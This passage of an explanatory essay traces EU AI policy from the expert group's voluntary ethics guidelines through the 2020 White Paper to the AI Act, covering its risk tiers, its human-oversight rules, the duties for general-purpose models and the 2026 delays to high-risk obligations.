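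Smuha replies that the consensus rule prevented any one interest from imposing its views on the others. It did, but it also lets a determined minority block a prohibition, which Metzinger says happened. Smuha also observes that every member signed, but a member could consider the text a bad compromise and still prefer it to none, as Metzinger evidently did. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* quotes him as saying that he was "not proud" of the compromise but that it was still the best text in the world on the subject.

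Smuha has a better answer to the charge that the guidelines served to delay regulation. The Commission had asked the group for non-binding guidelines, so critics who wanted law were addressing the wrong body. EU law on data protection, product safety and discrimination still applied, and the Commission never promised to hold back new legislation. Some companies may well have hoped for a delay, but the group's second document, published eleven weeks after the guidelines, worked against one by advising the Commission to consider binding rules.

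Metzinger also called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only people can deserve trust. After the consultation, the group had added a paragraph explaining that "trustworthy" referred to the people and organisations behind a system as well as the technology. Still, in an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine on higher education, Metzinger called the basic idea of the European approach exactly right and thought that ethically reliable technology could help Europe compete with the United States and China.

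### Industry's weight and the question of power

Companies had far more seats in the group than civil society but no majority, so the seat numbers alone do not show whether industry controlled it. Smuha adds that on the most controversial points, including general AI and beneficence, members often did not split into industry, academic and civil society camps. She does not say the same of the red lines, where Metzinger saw industry's influence most clearly.

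Industry's allies were not fully satisfied either. Eline Chivot of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, welcomed the proposals on talent and regulatory sandboxes. But in *EU AI Recommendations Err By Doubling Down on Ethics*, Chivot (2019) complained that the group had overemphasized ethics and ignored the chance to reform data protection law. Industry may still have prevented what it feared most.

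Michael Veale, a specialist in digital law at University College London, made a more fundamental criticism of the recommendations in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (Veale, 2020). He found significant flaws in how the group framed the problem and whose expertise it drew on, and argued that it had neglected the power that comes with control of data and computing infrastructure. For example, a regulator can require the hiring tool's developer to test for bias, but the developer would still depend on a few large companies for cloud services and data. The proposals against commercial surveillance address part of Veale's concern, but Smuha's defence does not answer the rest, since it deals mainly with procedure and the relation between ethics and law.

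### Uneven application

The European Court of Auditors later found that nothing ensured that organisations applied the guidelines uniformly. In its December draft, the group had promised a mechanism for organisations to formally endorse them. But the final assessment list still came with no self-certification scheme, as Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* noted, and organisations could add or leave out questions as they saw fit. Two developers of similar hiring tools could therefore reach opposite conclusions about fairness, and nobody was responsible for checking either conclusion.

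Smuha explains that the group allowed this flexibility because, although the seven requirements apply to all AI, members did not think a single checklist could suit every use. In *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2021), Charlotte Stix, who also coordinated the group, draws on its work to argue that broad participation and practical tools make ethical principles easier to put into policy. These are good reasons to adapt the questions to each sector, but not to make a company the only judge of its own answers. For systems that significantly affect people's lives, the group itself had recommended going beyond voluntary guidance.

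## How did voluntary guidelines lead to the White Paper and the AI Act?

In the 2018 strategy, the Commission relied on existing law and voluntary ethics guidelines. By February 2020, under a new president, it favoured binding requirements for high-risk systems, and in April 2021 it proposed the AI Act. The act turns most of the seven requirements in the Ethics Guidelines into legal duties for these systems. But in July 2026 the EU postponed those duties, and the first will not apply until December 2027.

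### The 2018 strategy on law

In the strategy, the European Commission said that self-regulation could provide the first benchmarks but did not regard it as a substitute for law. Public authorities still had to make sure that the rules respected the EU's values and fundamental rights, and the Commission would review those rules if necessary.

Legislation later addressed some of the problems the Commission listed in 2018. Advanced robots might act in ways nobody had foreseen when they went into operation, so both general and sector-specific safety rules might need revision. The Commission said consumers should know whether they are communicating with a machine, and suggested considering how they could reach a human and have a system's decisions corrected. It also expected cooperation on "legal solutions" to keep the single market from fragmenting. But it set no date for a law, and it promised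 to check any new proposal for its effect on innovation.

### A promise of legislation within 100 days

In July 2019, Ursula von der Leyen, then the candidate for Commission president, promised to propose legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days in office.

EDRi, a network of digital-rights organisations, found it hard to see how the Commission could do this in the time promised, even with the expert group's work to build on. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported rumours that the initiative would be "relatively hollow". Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner-designate for digital policy, repeated the promise at her hearing in the European Parliament but said she would be careful not to over-regulate. Digital Watch's report of the hearing, *Vestager promises EU ethical rules for AI*, refers to both "rules" and "guidelines", so it was not yet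 clear that the result would be binding.

Von der Leyen took office on 1 December 2019. The Commission met her deadline 80 days later with the White Paper, a consultation document, and published the draft law 14 months after that.

### The White Paper

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) has two halves. In the first, "ecosystem of excellence", the Commission continued its 2018 investment policy and promised a revised Coordinated Plan by the end of 2020. The second, "ecosystem of trust", was new and outlined a possible law on AI.

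The voluntary guidelines contributed directly to the case for the AI Act. After the pilot of the expert group's assessment list, the Commission concluded that existing law already reflected some of the guidelines' seven requirements, but in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight.

The Commission also saw weaknesses in the laws that did apply. EU safety law generally covered products but not services, and it was unclear whether software sold on its own was covered. The law dealt mainly with risks present when a product goes on sale, but an AI system may change later through updates or learning. Opaque systems also make existing rights harder to enforce. If nobody can reconstruct how a hiring tool ranked the candidates, a rejected applicant may be unable to prove illegal discrimination. The Commission cautiously concluded that new legislation specifically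 on AI "may be needed".

To keep the burden on companies proportionate, the Commission wanted to reserve the new requirements for high-risk systems. It proposed a test with two conditions, both of which a system had to meet:

1. Its users work in a sector where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector. The law would contain a complete list of these sectors.
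2. They use it in a way that is itself likely to cause significant risks, for example of injury or of legal consequences for a person.

Hospital software for scheduling appointments would meet the first condition but normally not the second. The Commission also proposed exceptions under which recruitment and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other physical features) would always count as high-risk. A tool that ranks job applicants would therefore fall under the law in any industry.

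The Commission outlined requirements on training data, record-keeping, information, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, with special rules for remote biometric identification. The list did not include societal and environmental well-being, one of the expert group's seven requirements. Developers of lower-risk systems could apply for a voluntary quality label and would have to meet its conditions once they used it.

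An earlier draft, leaked in January 2020, included the idea of a three-to-five-year ban on facial recognition in public places. Lexgo's *EU White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a note on a legal news site, pointed out that the published version did not mention the ban. The Commission instead announced a "broad European debate" on the circumstances, "if any", that might justify remote biometric identification in public. It said existing law already allowed such use only where it was justified, proportionate and subject to safeguards.

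### The public consultation

The consultation ran until June 2020 and drew 1,215 responses, including 406 from citizens and 352 from companies and business associations. Forty-two per cent of respondents wanted a new legal framework for AI, and another 33 per cent thought existing laws might need changes. Only 3 per cent considered existing law fully sufficient. Opinion was more divided on the details. Forty-three per cent agreed with limiting new requirements to high-risk systems, while 30 per cent had doubts. A general ban on remote biometric identification in public places had the support of 28 per cent.

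These percentages show that the Commission could count on support for legislation among the organisations and people who followed the subject, but they do not measure public opinion, because the respondents chose to take part. GovAI, a research institute that supported legislation, argued in its *Consultation on the European Commission’s White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* that accidents and misuse could destroy the trust that a European AI industry would need to flourish.

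In October 2020, 14 of the 27 member states, led by Denmark, urged the Commission to use softer instruments such as self-regulation and voluntary labels. That month, the European Parliament formally asked the Commission to propose a law.

### The April 2021 package

The Commission introduced the AI Act proposal and the 2021 review in a single communication. They continued the two halves of the White Paper, investment and trust. The investment half remained a voluntary plan for governments, while the trust half became a draft regulation that would apply directly in every member state once the EU adopted it.

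The proposal replaced the White Paper's division into high-risk and other systems with four tiers:

- prohibited practices;
- high-risk systems, which must meet detailed requirements;
- systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots, whose users must know that they are dealing with a machine;
- all other systems, which have no new duties.

The White Paper had no prohibited tier, although it mentioned that Germany's Data Ethics Commission had recommended a five-level system ending in a complete ban. In 2021 the Commission proposed to ban certain forms of manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public. It thus took up the expert group's call to ban mass scoring and restored part of the facial recognition ban it had dropped a year earlier.

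The proposal also abandoned the two-part test. A system could now be high-risk by either of two routes. The first covered AI in products that already needed an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. The second was a list of specific uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and policing. Because the Commission had already combined sector and use in the list, companies only had to check whether their system was on it. Recruitment no longer needed an exception, and credit scoring was listed even though finance had not been among the White Paper's examples of risky sectors.

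During the negotiations, the Parliament and the Council brought back something like the test's second condition. A listed system is exempt from the high-risk rules if it does not pose a significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider assesses this itself and must document the assessment. Systems that profile people do not qualify for the exemption, so the maker of a tool that ranks job applicants cannot use it.

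### Human oversight, from guideline to Article 14

The expert group's Ethics Guidelines distinguished several degrees of human oversight, from a person who can intervene in every decision to one who supervises the whole system and decides when to use it. The European Commission's White Paper gave practical examples. An official might have to confirm every refusal of social security benefits before it takes effect, whereas a bank might let a system refuse a credit card application as long as a person could review the refusal afterwards. A driverless car might have a stop button or be designed to stop automatically in poor visibility.

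Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, resist the tendency to rely on it too heavily, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer, such as an employer that uses a hiring tool, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

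Article 14 of the AI Act requires less human oversight than the White Paper described in its example of social security benefits. An employer that uses AI to rank job applicants must have someone who can overrule the ranking, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to review each rejected application. The General Data Protection Regulation separately restricts decisions made entirely by machine. The AI Act is stricter on remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

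### Which of the seven requirements became binding

The legislators acknowledged the link to the guidelines by listing all seven requirements in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains the law's aims. The table shows what became of each requirement.

| Requirement | Main duties for high-risk systems | What stays voluntary or falls under other law |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Design the system for oversight; appoint trained overseers | Wider support for people's autonomy |
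| Technical robustness and safety | Manage risks; ensure suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Standards above the legal level |
| Privacy and data governance | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data | Privacy itself, under data protection law |
| Transparency | Keep technical documents and logs; give deployers instructions | Fuller explanations than the act requires |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Check data for bias; meet accessibility rules | Diverse development teams; consultation of those affected |
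| Societal and environmental well-being | No general duty | Codes of conduct, for example on energy use |
| Accountability | Run a quality management system; assess conformity; report serious incidents | Compensation, under liability law |

Six of the seven requirements therefore have at least a partial counterpart in binding law. The counterpart for fairness is among the weaker ones. Providers must check their data for bias and take measures against it, but the act, like the expert group's assessment list, sets no threshold for an unacceptable difference between groups. For systems below the high-risk tier, the requirements remain largely voluntary. The act replaced the White Paper's quality label with codes of conduct, which it encourages companies to adopt for these systems.

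The AI Act also changes who judges compliance, though less than the White Paper suggested. The Commission had wanted an objective assessment before a high-risk system went on the market. Under the Act, providers carry out this assessment themselves for most of the listed uses, including recruitment. But authorities can inspect the result and impose fines, which they could not do under the guidelines.

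### What the strategy did not lead to

The Commission designed the 2021 proposal around the intended use of each system. This worked poorly for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, because companies can build the same model into a hiring tool, a search engine or a tutoring program. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the negotiations, and the Parliament and the Council added a separate chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide by its research service, explains that the act regulates systems by their risks but general-purpose models by their capabilities.

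Providers of these models must document them, inform the companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model could pose large-scale risks, its provider must also test it, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations could pose such risks.

Nothing in the 2018 strategy or the seven requirements suggested duties of this kind. The closest precedent is the passage on long-term risks that divided the expert group. The AI Act mentions problems of control and models that copy themselves among the risks that deserve attention, but legislators took up the subject because of the rapid progress of language models, not because of the guidelines.

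The Commission achieved less on liability than it had planned. In the White Paper, it asked whether people harmed by AI should have to prove less in court, because they may be unable to trace how a system caused the damage. In September 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in certain cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect the Parliament and the Council to agree, and it withdrew it later that year. Part of the plan survives in a new Product Liability Directive, which covers software. Governments must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It helps people injured by a defective product but not, for example, an applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring tool.

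### Competing explanations of the turn to law

Some accounts emphasise the protection of rights, which fits the Commission's decision to single out recruitment and biometric surveillance because of their effects on individuals. It also fits the ban on social scoring by public authorities, which concern for trade can hardly explain.

Others see the act mainly as a way to prevent diverging national rules. Troels Krarup and Maja Horst (2023) describe European AI policy as the making of a digital single market. The first recital of the proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206* (2021), supports this view. It gives the act's purpose as improving the internal market and refers to preventing member states from imposing their own restrictions. Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that common rules might even stop governments from adopting stricter protections.

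But the recital is weak evidence of the Commission's motive. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so the Commission had to present the act largely as market legislation whatever its reasons. The fragmentation was also still mostly a prospect in 2020. The Commission cited the German recommendation, a Danish prototype for a data ethics seal and a voluntary certification scheme in Malta, none of which was a binding national law.

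A third explanation is global competition. The law scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies around the world adopt EU rules to keep access to the EU market. The Atlantic Council's *Von der Leyen, new Commission take aim at AI legislation* predicted that the EU would become the leading regulator of AI, as it had for privacy. The Commission hoped so too, and it wanted the rules to cover foreign companies that offer AI in the EU. But the rules would have had to cover those companies anyway to protect Europeans from foreign products.

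The developments of 2019 explain the timing better than any of these motives, all of which the Commission had already mentioned in 2018 while it still relied on voluntary guidelines. Von der Leyen made a public promise with a deadline, the expert group recommended considering binding rules, and the pilot of its assessment list helped identify where existing law fell short. The EU's power to regulate the single market then provided most of the legal basis for acting, and it influenced the form of the law more than the choice of what to ban.

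### The AI Act in December 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of these dates and took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; a duty to promote staff's knowledge of AI |
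| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; most rules on authorities and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban; marking of AI output by generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the listed high-risk uses, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
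| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, originally due on 2 August 2027 |

The ninth ban took effect only days ago. It covers AI-generated sexual or intimate content made without consent, and child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The maximum fine for failing to mark AI output is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover.

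The Parliament and the Council justified the delay by pointing to missing technical standards and unprepared national authorities. The standards matter because a company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the act. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament.

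The omnibus also relaxed some duties. Companies originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they need only take measures to support that knowledge. The European Parliament and Council also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI used only for convenience or efficiency does not normally make a product high-risk. The high-risk requirements for machinery will come through that sector's own safety law. Governments have until August 2027 to open a regulatory sandbox, although the Coordinated Plan had encouraged them to do so by the end of 2020.

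The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the act too demanding and had hoped for deeper cuts. Her paper *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", and she thinks the EU has only gained time. That is largely true of the high-risk requirements, which the omnibus left mostly intact. But the delay also permanently exempts more systems. The high-risk rules do not cover systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, except those whose design later changes significantly and those for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. A company that launches a hiring tool in mid-2027 can therefore keep selling the unchanged tool to private employers without ever complying with Article 14. Under the original timetable, the tool would have had to comply from its first day on sale.
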